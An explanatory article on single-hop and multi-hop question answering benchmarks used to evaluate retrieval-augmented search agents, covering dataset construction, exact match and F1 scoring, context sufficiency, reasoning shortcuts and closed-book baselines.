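# Single-Hop and Multi-Hop Question Answering as Tests of Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning Agents

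## Single-hop questions, multi-hop questions and search agents

In question answering, a branch of language processing, a program receives a factual question in ordinary words and returns a short answer, such as a name, a date, or yes or no. Researchers sort the questions by how much looking-up they take. A hop is one step of finding a fact in a document, either the answer or a fact needed for the next step. A single-hop question, such as "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?", can be answered from one document. A multi-hop question is written to require facts from two or more documents, and often one fact is needed to find the next.

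Single-hop and multi-hop questions have both become standard tests for search agents, which are language models that decide when to search a collection of documents, write the queries, read the results and then answer. The question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" comes from the *MuSiQue* benchmark (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), which also supplies its decomposition, meaning the single-hop sub-questions it consists of and the order in which they depend on each other. The first sub-question is "Who was the first President of Namibia?", and its answer is Sam Nujoma. The second is "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?", and its answer, Hifikepunye Pohamba, also answers the original question. Nujoma, who appears in neither the original question nor the final answer, is the bridge entity, meaning the person, place or thing found in one hop and used in the next.

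### From one search to a loop of searches

A language model can answer some questions from model memory, which is what it retains of its training text, but this memory is patchy. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) found that a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered only 19% of its 4,000 questions about the least-known subjects, and that larger models did little better on these questions than smaller ones. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020), combines the model's memory with text fetched from outside. In its simplest form, RAG searches once, using the question as the query. A program called a retriever ranks passages from a fixed collection of documents, the corpus, by how well they match the query and returns the top few. The model then reads the question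 and the passages together and writes an answer.

For the Namibian question, that one query will probably return passages about Namibia and its presidency, but it may not return the one that records who followed Nujoma. If that passage mentions only Nujoma and Pohamba, its wording has little in common with the question. The query "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" would find it, but a system without Nujoma's name in memory cannot write that query until it has read the result of the first one.

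Measurements in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) fit this account. The paper tested a seven-billion-parameter model with and without a single search. On Natural Questions, a single-hop benchmark, the search raised the share of correct answers from 13.4% to 34.9%. On MuSiQue, it raised the share from 3.1% to 5.8%. MuSiQue is harder in other ways too, so the missing second query cannot fully explain the gap between the two gains.

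A search agent replaces the single search with a loop. Jin and colleagues prompt their model to reason whenever it receives new information, search if it lacks some knowledge, and answer once it needs nothing more. The model puts its reasoning, queries and answer between different pairs of text markers. When the model writes the marker that closes a query, the surrounding software pauses it, runs the search, and inserts the top three passages between another pair of markers. The model then continues with all the preceding text in its context. If it produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a line telling it to rethink. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches its action limit.

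One complete attempt of this kind is called a rollout. In a good rollout on the Namibian question, the model would first reason that it is missing the first president's name, then search for it and retrieve a passage naming Nujoma. It would use that name in its next step of reasoning, search for Nujoma's successor, retrieve a passage naming Pohamba, and answer with that name.

*GrepSeek* (Salemi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop as a series of triples (*t*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ), called a rollout, where *t*ᵢ is the reasoning at step *i*, *a*ᵢ the action and *o*ᵢ the resulting observation from the corpus. The model generates *t*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ from the question and all the earlier triples, so the second query *a*₂ can depend on the first result *o*₁, which one-search RAG does not allow. The GrepSeek agent uses the same loop even though it searches for text with shell commands instead of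 a ranking retriever.

The number of hops in a question can differ from the number of searches an agent runs, because the agent may need several searches to find one fact or may find two facts in one passage. The GrepSeek agent issued 2.3 to 2.7 commands per question on single-hop benchmarks and 2.8 to 3.8 on multi-hop benchmarks that use the same Wikipedia corpus.

### The seven shared benchmarks

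Jin and colleagues tested their agent on seven sets of questions, and Salemi and colleagues still used the same seven in 2026, plus a newer one. Three of the original seven are single-hop, though Jin and colleagues label them "general question answering", which is perhaps the more careful name, since nobody wrote them with hops in mind.

**Natural Questions** contains real queries that people typed into Google. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues showed each query to an annotator along with one Wikipedia page. The annotator marked the paragraph, table or list that held the answer, and a short answer if there was one. A typical item is "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", with the answer "jet-black".

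Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built **TriviaQA** by collecting about 95,000 questions by quiz enthusiasts, with answers, from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, and only then searching for documents that contained the answers. The question about *The Eagle Has Landed* comes from this dataset (the answer is Jack Higgins). Quiz questions tend to be wordy and full of clues, and any one of the clues may be enough to identify the answer.

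Mallen and colleagues generated the roughly 14,000 questions in **PopQA** automatically from facts in Wikidata, a structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They put each subject into a hand-written template for one of 16 relations, such as a work's author or a film's director. The subjects range from famous to very obscure, and questions about the obscure ones are hard to answer from a model's memory alone.

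The other four are multi-hop. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built **HotpotQA** by showing crowd workers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and asking for questions that needed both. It has 112,779 questions, mostly two-hop, which fall into two main kinds.

A bridge question runs through an intermediate entity, as the Namibian one does. An example from HotpotQA is "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" One paragraph identifies the player as Buddy Hield, and Hield's own paragraph gives the team, the Sacramento Kings. An agent has to identify Hield before it can search for his paragraph. A comparison question asks how two named things compare on some property, such as "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" The answer is yes. Finding it still takes two documents, but both band names are in the question, so an agent could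 write both queries before reading anything.

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces **2WikiMultiHopQA**, a dataset of 192,606 questions generated from Wikipedia and Wikidata with templates. It has two types of bridge questions. Compositional questions state both steps ("Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?"), while inference questions combine them in one term, such as "maternal grandfather" for the mother's father. The dataset also has comparison questions and bridge-comparison questions, which mix the two kinds, such as "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" Bridge-comparison questions draw on four paragraphs, in this case one for each film and one for each director.

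**MuSiQue** has questions with up to four hops. Trivedi and colleagues built it from single-hop questions in five existing datasets, including Natural Questions. They chained together questions where the answer to one appears in the next, removed chains with a step that a model could answer without the step before it, and had crowd workers phrase each chain as one question. The set has 24,814 questions, and the longer ones can be hard to read. One asks when Napoleon occupied the city where a certain woman's mother died, and identifies the woman only by the style she brought to the French court. *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023), a study of combining several sources of knowledge, used only the two-hop questions and noted that many of the longer ones are unnatural and hard even for people to follow.

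**Bamboogle**, which Press and colleagues published in 2022, has only 125 two-hop questions, all written by hand. According to *ParallelSearch* (2025), a paper on agents that run several searches at once, the writers read random Wikipedia articles and combined two unrelated facts about each article's topic. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) describes the aim as a set of questions whose answers no single search query would find. Each question is worth 0.8 percentage points, and a score near 40% has a standard error of more than four points, so small differences between agents mean very little.

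### Exact match and token F1

Nearly all published scores on these benchmarks come from two string comparisons that Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) defined for *SQuAD*, an earlier reading-comprehension benchmark. Both comparisons first remove punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" from the texts, and the usual scripts also convert capitals to lower case.

Exact match (EM) is 1 if the normalised answer equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "Hifikepunye Pohamba", then "hifikepunye pohamba." scores 1 and "President Hifikepunye Pohamba" scores 0, although any human marker would accept it. Even human answers on SQuAD reached only 77.0% EM, mostly because people differed on which inessential words to include.

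Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision *P* is the fraction of the words in the given answer that also occur in the reference, recall *R* is the fraction of the words in the reference that occur in the given answer, and

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If the answer is "President Barack Obama" and the reference is "Barack Obama", *P* is 2/3 and *R* is 1, so F1 is 0.8. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score is used.

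Partial credit can give a wrong answer to a multi-hop question a high score. Ho and colleagues give the example "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" The answer is John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter, and the bridge entity is the father, John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter. If an agent stopped one hop early and named the father, its answer would share five of six words with the reference, for an F1 of 0.83 and an exact match of 0. Few cases are this extreme, but the example is a reason to use both metrics.

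Jin and colleagues report exact match, while Salemi and colleagues use token F1 as their main score on these seven benchmarks, so their results cannot be compared without conversion. Mallen and colleagues used an even looser rule for PopQA, counting an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer.

### Supplied paragraphs and open search

The same question can also be posed with different amounts of help. In the supplied-paragraph setting, the system receives the question and a small set of paragraphs. Some are supporting documents, which contain the facts the question was written to require, and the rest are distractors. HotpotQA supplies two supporting paragraphs and eight distractors whose wording resembles the question. 2WikiMultiHopQA also supplies ten paragraphs, and MuSiQue supplies twenty. The system doesn't have to search a large collection, so this setting mostly tests reading.

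In the open-search setting, the system receives only the question and has to find its own evidence. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) made open versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA by discarding the accompanying documents. For Natural Questions, it kept only items with a short answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words). The corpus that Jin and Salemi and their colleagues search comes from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oguz and colleagues, 2020), which split the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each.

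Yang and colleagues ran one baseline system on HotpotQA in both settings. In the open setting, the system used a single query per question to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million, and then read the top ten. Its performance dropped in this setting, by an amount that depended heavily on the kind of question.

| HotpotQA questions (development set) | Token F1, ten supplied paragraphs | Token F1, open search |
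|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 59.1 | 30.4 |
| Comparison | 55.1 | 50.7 |

Scores fell by almost half on bridge questions but very little on comparison questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the wording, since a comparison question usually names both things to look up, while a bridge question leaves one out. The baseline could not search again after reading a name, and the agent loop adds that step.

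How a system gets its evidence can affect its score more than how new the system is. In 2021, the best model that Trivedi and colleagues tested on MuSiQue reached a token F1 of 49.8 when given twenty paragraphs. In 2026, the far larger GrepSeek model reached 30.1 when searching all of Wikipedia. The comparison is rough because the older model had trained on MuSiQue and GrepSeek had not, but a MuSiQue score is hard to interpret without knowing what text the system was given or had to search.

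## When one retrieved document is enough

The text that a system can search also settles which questions are single-hop. A question is answerable from one document if some document in the corpus lets a competent reader, human or machine, give the right answer, and the reader could not give it from the question alone. Let *M*(*q*, *d*) be the answer that reader *M* gives to question *q* after reading document *d*, and *M*(*q*, ∅) its answer with nothing to read. For reader *M* and corpus *C*, the condition is that

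*M*(*q*, ∅) is wrong, and *M*(*q*, *d*) is right for at least one *d* in *C*.

*LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) measures the usefulness of a single passage in nearly the same way, as a model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy without it.

The condition that one document be enough to answer a question is too easy to meet if taken literally. A reader can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, whatever the document contains. A reader given one chosen document can also assume that it contains the answer. The document should therefore support the answer too, meaning that a reader who found it among other documents would have grounds for choosing it.

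### The same question in different settings

Whether one document is enough can depend on the other documents supplied with it. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a HotpotQA question that asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. One paragraph states that the reserve protects bonobos, and another that the bonobo used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten supplied paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can take the name from it without finding out what the reserve protects. This shortcut skips a hop, but it fails in an open search of Wikipedia, which describes many animals.

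Whether one document is enough also depends on how the corpus divides its text. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang et al., 2024) uses the question of when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. Answering it takes two facts: the British Railways Board published the guide, and the board operated from 1963 to 2001. If one page contains both facts, one document is enough. But if the corpus splits pages into 100-word passages, as the usual Wikipedia corpus does, the two facts may end up in separate documents. If the corpus lacks one of the facts, more searches won't find it. Some supporting documents, for example, are missing from the 2018 Wikipedia passages.

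A model can also need fewer documents when it already knows some of the facts. A model that remembers Sam Nujoma as Namibia's first president needs only the passage on who succeeded him. Joren and colleagues found real cases of this, including a question about an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* and her role in a television comedy. The supplied text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, and a model still answered correctly. Even for questions that a model cannot answer unaided, the useful passages differ between models. Zhang and colleagues collected sets of useful passages for four models, and each model answered best with its own set.

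Even when one document in the corpus answers a question, an agent can fail if its retriever doesn't find that document. Salemi and colleagues ran a single search for each question in PopQA, where every question asks for one fact, and gave a model the top three passages. The model's token F1 was 32.4 with BM25, a retriever that matches words, and 50.5 with a large embedding model, which compares texts by meaning. The questions, corpus and reading model were the same in both runs.

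### Facts, documents, searches and inference steps

People often use "number of hops" for any of four different counts:

- the facts needed, meaning the separate statements that the answer rests on;
- the documents needed, meaning the smallest number of documents in the corpus that hold those facts between them;
- the searches needed, meaning the fewest queries that will bring those documents back, given the retriever and what the agent knows when it writes each query;
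- the inference steps needed, meaning operations on facts already found, such as carrying a name from one fact into another, comparing two values or subtracting.

The table gives these counts for six cases. The last is adapted from *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026), which describes a doctor asking for several parts of a patient's record at once.

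| Question and setting | Facts | Documents | Searches | Inference steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| When did the railway guide's publisher cease to exist? (both facts on one page) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same question (separate pages, the second findable only by the publisher's name) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members? (one query returns both pages) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
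| For what share of its existence was the British Railways Board responsible for most British rail services? (all dates on one page) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| What are a patient's medications, diet and allergies? (three records, one search each) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Any two of the counts differ in at least one row. The question about the board's existence shows most clearly why hops shouldn't be equated with reasoning. According to its page, the board existed from 1963 to 2001, and its main role ended in 1997. The reader needs only this document, but has to do two subtractions and a division to find that the main role lasted 34 of the board's 38 years, or about 89%.

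The four counts don't measure whether searches have to happen in a particular order. If no single query returned both band pages, the band question would have the same counts as the railway question when its facts are on separate pages. But an agent could look up the bands in either order, or both at once, while it has to find the railway guide's publisher before it can search for the publisher's history.

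One search returns two needed documents more often than the term "multi-hop" suggests. In *DetouR*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) used each question unchanged as a BM25 query and retrieved 66.6% of the supporting pages on HotpotQA and 61.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each HotpotQA question has two supporting pages, so the search must have returned both for at least 33% of the questions. The share would be higher if it returned neither page for some questions.

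Comparison questions probably account for much of this. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) tested how well an embedding model separates supporting paragraphs from distractors using only the question. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On comparison questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, which name both things to look up, the model scored about 0.97. On compositional questions, it scored only 0.71 for the paragraphs that contain the answer and 0.98 for the other supporting paragraphs, which the question usually names.

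### Measuring whether the retrieved text is enough

Joren and colleagues proposed a test, which needs no reference answer, for whether the text supplied with a question is enough to answer it. The text is "sufficient context" if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in it. The definition allows reasoning across several facts but not inventing links between them. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

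Sufficiency is a looser property than one-document answerability. A context can be sufficient even if it contains many documents, the plausible answer it supports is wrong, or the reader already knew that answer. The looser definition is useful because an agent in use has no reference answer to check against, but can still assess whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts to test whether a model could apply the definition. They made the set hard by including contexts that mention the right names but lack the needed fact. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, shown one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels, making eight errors. Checking whether the context contained the reference answer matched 81% of the labels. Because the set is small, Gemini's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

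Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to rate contexts from whole benchmarks. It rated the context sufficient for 77.4% of questions in FreshQA, a set of time-sensitive questions with hand-picked web pages. The share was about 44% for HotpotQA with five retrieved passages and 44.6% for MuSiQue with its twenty supplied paragraphs. The MuSiQue figure is strange because those paragraphs are supposed to include every supporting document. They cut the text off at 6,000 tokens, but raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference.

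Rater error probably explains some of the shortfall. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same rating task on a mix of complete contexts and contexts with supporting passages removed. GPT-4o was right in 84% of HotpotQA cases but only 65% of cases from MuSiQue's answerable questions, so the method seems less reliable when the answer depends on a longer chain of facts.

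In other cases, competent readers could disagree about the right label. Jain and Garimella asked a model several times whether a passage was enough to tell how much Metallica earned from its 2004 tour. According to the passage, the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. In one run the model accepted the passage as sufficient, and in another it objected that the total might include other income.

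To find out whether one document is enough, the tester has to judge each document separately. Joren and colleagues did something close to this with a smaller rater that could not fit the whole context. They split the text into 1,600-token chunks and counted the context as sufficient if any single chunk was. This method agreed with 88% of their labels, but a chunk of that size can hold several passages.

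Kumar scored single paragraphs by turning each question into a statement and using a language model trained to judge entailment, or whether one text establishes another. On SQuAD, a single-hop benchmark, the mean estimated probability that the supporting paragraph established the statement was 0.69. On HotpotQA, one supporting paragraph scored only 0.10, while the two together scored 0.56. Length does not explain the rise, since a supporting paragraph paired with a distractor was longer than the two supporting paragraphs but scored 0.13.

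The gap is large, but entailment is a stricter test than answerability, because a paragraph can give a reader the answer without confirming every clue in the question. People and models answer many HotpotQA questions without one of the supporting paragraphs.

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, come closest to counting the documents needed. Their system, Certify, splits a question into lookups, which each need a passage, and computed steps, which don't, such as picking the earlier of two dates. It searches for one lookup at a time, then discards passages until removing any other would break the derivation. The remaining set may not be the smallest possible, because a page that Certify never retrieved might state two of the facts at once.

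Zhang and Sun also chose test questions that fit both parts of the definition of answerability. They dropped any question that either of two models could answer without text in five attempts. To make unanswerable versions of the remaining questions, they deleted a needed passage and any others they found in the corpus that stated the same fact. In an audit, an estimated 2.6% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA versions and 4.6% of the MuSiQue versions still contained the fact. A benchmark's list of supporting documents is therefore not a complete list of the documents that could supply the needed fact.

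The reader model also answered more accurately from smaller contexts. On the questions that Certify answered, an eight-billion-parameter model was right 80.0% of the time when given the minimal set of passages and its derivation, and 56.7% of the time when given everything retrieved. Part of the gain came from the derivation, which supplies intermediate answers. On a subset of the questions, with passages alone, the model was right 74.0% of the time from the minimal set and 59.3% of the time from everything retrieved.

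Other recent systems use sufficiency to decide when to stop searching. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with a score from 0 to 1, and its agent stops searching once the score passes a threshold. Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the original definition, describe a Google product in which a checking model identifies what is missing and triggers another search for it. They report that the product answers 90.1% of questions correctly on a multi-hop benchmark, but it also plans and rewrites queries, so how much the check contributes is unknown.

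The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026), which checks whether the retrieved context is enough to answer the question, wrongly accepted 6.44% of insufficient contexts on HotpotQA and wrongly rejected 31.60% of sufficient ones. A wrong rejection does less harm, since it usually leads to an extra search, while a wrong acceptance lets the agent answer too early.

### What a right answer shows about an agent

To get a one-document question right, a model that can't answer it without searching must write a query that retrieves the document, find the answer in it, and stop to answer once it has the evidence. Without searching, Salemi and colleagues' model reached a token F1 of 55.7 on TriviaQA but only 23.6 on PopQA, so a right answer on PopQA is better evidence of searching.

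Questions that one document can answer are only a mild test of query writing, because they usually name the thing to look up. On Natural Questions, Salemi and colleagues' model scored 50.7 after one search with the question as the query. An agent they trained with Jin and colleagues' method also scored 50.7, though it could write its own queries and search again with the same retriever. On MuSiQue, the single-search model scored 14.9 and the agent scored 27.2. One-document questions demand more when the obvious query fails, as it did on PopQA when GrepSeek's exact text matching failed on accented letters in a name.

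A model's reading can be tested more fairly when it already has the evidence. In the question-context pairs that Joren and colleagues labelled sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 14.3% of the questions wrongly. The questions came from sets such as PopQA and Natural Questions, so long chains of reasoning are unlikely to explain all of these errors.

Correct answers are especially weak evidence that an agent knows when to stop searching. On one-document questions, an agent that always searches once and then answers will look as if it has good judgement. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of training a model and showed that high answer scores can hide poor judgement about evidence. The model trained only on sufficient contexts had the best exact match and F1 on ordinary answerable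 questions, but it never declined to answer when the context was insufficient.

Judging whether an agent had good reason to stop searching requires inspecting its rollout. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, a benchmark that labels the evidence at each turn as clear or unclear and as sufficient or insufficient. A well-calibrated agent answers only when the evidence is both clear and sufficient. According to *DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write documentation, search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of rollouts in the SeekBench evaluation.

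One-document questions don't test whether an agent can carry a result from one document to the next. The agent doesn't have to take a name from one passage and search for it, or decide which of two unknowns to look up first. It also doesn't have to notice that it has one needed document but lacks another, or trace a wrong answer back to a mistaken bridge entity. These questions can still require reasoning, since an agent that has found the page on the British Railways Board still has to do two subtractions and a division.

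## Multi-hop questions that one document, or none, can answer

Multi-hop questions are meant to test whether a system can combine facts from different documents, but some can be answered without every fact in the chain they describe. Min and colleagues showed in 2019 how common such shortcuts are in HotpotQA, using a model that could not combine two documents.

### Reading one paragraph at a time

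Min and colleagues' model, based on Google's BERT language model, processed each HotpotQA question with each of its ten supplied paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produced a candidate answer (either a span of the text, "yes" or "no") and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then returned the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. Because the model never had two paragraphs in its input, it could not use a name from one to find the answer in another.

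The model reached a token F1 of 67.08 on the validation questions, while the leading system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 69.76 on the hidden test questions. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, the model still scored 52.13.

The earlier question about the Congolese reserve and the bonobo's former name shows how a question can still be answerable when cut to five words, in this case "What is the former name". HotpotQA selected the eight distractors by TF-IDF, a word-matching score that gives rare words more weight, and the rare words in this question are the reserve's French name. The distractors therefore describe places such as a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, a national park in Guadeloupe and several small Caribbean islands. One mentions goats and another tortoises, but none gives an animal's former name. All eight resemble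 the reserve paragraph, which a reader can skip, rather than the paragraph that holds the answer.

People can use these shortcuts too. Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in language processing. Those who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.37 F1. A different group, who did not see the supporting paragraph that lacks the answer, scored 82.06, about five points lower, even though the questions were written to require that paragraph.

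To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the supplied paragraphs into account. They set aside four because the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous.

| Type of bridge question | Share | Example, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Needs several hops | 27% | In what city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? |
| Weak distractors | 35% | What government post did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? |
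| Redundant clues | 26% | Which American industrialist, the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? |
| Plainly single-hop | 8% | When did Poison release the album *Shut Up, Make Love*? |

The Hefferline question needs both hops because the distractors describe other universities, so the reader must find out which one employed Hefferline. In the second example, only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government post, so the reader can ignore the film. In the third, Kaiser Ventures had one founder, so the clue about shipbuilding is unnecessary, whatever other documents are present.

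Comparison questions were better tests of multi-hop reasoning. Min and colleagues classified them with automatic rules and labeled 45% as multi-hop, including questions about which of two writers was born first. The single-paragraph model scored 54.46 F1 on these, close to chance for a choice between two options. Another 36% need both documents only in some cases. For example, one document is enough to answer whether two things are both magazines if it shows that one of them is not. The model scored 70.54 F1 on the 17% classified as single-hop.

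### Harder distractors

More than a third of the bridge questions had shortcuts because of weak distractors, so Min and colleagues tried to find better ones. For each question, they took the 50 Wikipedia opening paragraphs that best matched its wording and kept the eight that their model rated most likely to contain the answer. Only about a tenth of the new distractors were among the old ones.

The model's F1 dropped from 67.08 to 46.84. When Min and colleagues chose distractors for the training questions in the same way and retrained the model, its F1 rose to 60.10, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. A stricter version kept only distractor paragraphs about the same type of thing as the supporting ones, such as people. F1 dropped to 40.73, and retraining raised it to 58.42.

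The recovered points can't have come from learning to combine paragraphs, since the retrained model still read one paragraph at a time. The new distractors had misled the first model because they contained the cues it relied on, and the model learned other cues in retraining. Min and colleagues suspect that the underlying problem is choosing distractors by word matching. A good distractor for the bonobo question would describe another animal whose name has changed, but such a paragraph would share few words with the question, so it would probably not be among the 50 candidates.

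### Single sentences and disconnected facts

Chen and Durrett (2019) ran a similar test on single sentences in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*. Their model scored each sentence separately against the question and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked correctly for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice, and for 88.0% of questions in the single-hop benchmark SQuAD.

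One HotpotQA question asks in what city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The question does not name the bridge entity, the Oberoi Group. But the sentence with the answer describes the group as a hotel company with its head office in Delhi. This repeats so much of the question that a model can find the sentence without learning how the family and the group are connected. Chen and Durrett warn that the 57.2% may overestimate the share of questions that need no second hop, because some sentences contain several plausible answers and the reader needs other text to choose between them.

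Chen and Durrett also tested a model given only the question and the answer options, with no text to read. On WikiHop, a multi-hop benchmark with multiple-choice answers, it chose correctly 59.70% of the time. In some cases only one option is the right type, such as the only organisation in a list when the question asks for an employer. They then made a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA with nine random wrong options. The model without text scored 68.01%, and the better of two models trained on the same options with the paragraphs scored 70.01%. Search benchmarks rarely list options, but yes-or-no and comparison questions make guessing easier in much the same way.

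Ho and colleagues tested a single-hop BERT model on their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it scored 8.7 F1 points lower than on HotpotQA. They take this as a sign that many of their questions need several hops. But some of the gap may be because their questions are harder in general, since a multi-hop model also answered fewer of them correctly than it did on HotpotQA.

All these tests use deliberately limited models. They show that a model can do well without connecting facts, but a model that sees all the paragraphs might still connect them. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) designed a test that can be applied to any model. It detects answering without connecting facts, which they call "disconnected reasoning". A year later, the same group released MuSiQue, which they built to block such shortcuts.

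Suppose a question comes with a context *C*, which includes a set *F* of supporting facts. Split *F* into two non-empty parts, *F*₁ and *F*₂, and run the model twice:

- once on *C* without *F*₂;
- once on *C* without *F*₁.

The test splits a question's supporting facts into two groups, *F*₁ and *F*₂, and runs the model once without each group. It then keeps whichever of the two answers the model is more confident in. Neither run had all the supporting facts, so if that answer is right, the model did not need to connect *F*₁ with *F*₂. A set of *n* facts can be split in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, and the model needs to succeed on only one of them. HotpotQA questions have two supporting paragraphs and so one split, while a question with four facts has seven.

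Their example is the question "Which country gained independence when the Cold War started?" The model is meant to find the year the Cold War started, 1947, and then the country that became independent that year, India. But if only one fact in the context mentions a country becoming independent, the model can answer "India" without using the fact about the Cold War.

Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to XLNet, a language model from 2019 that scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA answers. Disconnected reasoning could account for 54.4 of those points, leaving 17.5 that seemed to depend on combining facts. The remainder was about the same for a much simpler, older network. On a stricter score, which also required identifying the supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the older network by 14 points, but only 3 of them came from combining facts. To check the test itself, the group ran it on a model that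 could read only one paragraph at a time, and it correctly attributed nearly all of that model's score to disconnected reasoning.

They also measured how far the dataset itself allows this behaviour by training XLNet directly on the split contexts, where it reached 59.8 F1. They then added versions of each question with a supporting paragraph missing, and gave credit for an answer only if the model also recognised which versions had enough evidence. The best score from disconnected reasoning fell to 40.7.

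The test has two weaknesses. A model that answers correctly without a paragraph may still use that paragraph when it is there, so the 54.4 points measure what XLNet could do without connecting facts, which may differ from what it did with the paragraph present. The test would also unfairly penalise a model that already knows the missing fact and connects it properly to the one it can see, as Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge. This second weakness matters much more now because current models know far more than XLNet did.

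### Answering from memory

A model that remembers the whole chain of facts, or just the final answer, needs no documents. Researchers measure this with a closed-book test, in which the model receives only the question. MuSiQue was designed to exclude questions that models could answer this way, but the filtering relied on the models of 2021. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) points out that Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scores over 26% F1 on MuSiQue without any documents.

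Two papers from 2026 give closed-book scores for other models. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* tested a base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and *Hi-Q*, which presents a system for splitting questions during search, tested two OpenAI models.

| Model, given only the question | Benchmark | EM | Token F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | HotpotQA, bridge questions | 12.4 | 23.0 | *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* |
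| Qwen3-32B-Base | MuSiQue | 3.1 | 13.1 | *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* |
| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 29.4 | 39.7 | *Hi-Q* |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.1 | 28.8 | *Hi-Q* |
| GPT-4o-mini | MuSiQue | 13.1 | 21.7 | *Hi-Q* |
| GPT-5 | MuSiQue | 25.0 | 37.6 | *Hi-Q* |

Models don't score near 100 even with all the evidence, so these scores are not as low as they look. *Toryx Stratum* (Sánchez, Dehnad and Siero, 2026) gave five frontier models from October 2026 every supporting passage, mixed in with distractors. Their exact-match scores were 62 to 70 on HotpotQA, 74 to 83 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 58 to 67 on MuSiQue. On MuSiQue, GPT-5 therefore got roughly two-fifths as many answers right from memory as the newer models did with the evidence. This fraction is approximate because the samples of questions were different, and the newer models could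 probably answer more questions from memory than GPT-5 can.

Switching to a model that remembers more can raise a score as much as adding search. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o-mini's exact match was 13.1 closed-book, meaning without search, and 24.4 when it searched the full corpus using IRCoT, a method that alternates reasoning with retrieval. GPT-5 scored 25.0 closed-book. Comparing search agents built on different models therefore requires each model's closed-book score.

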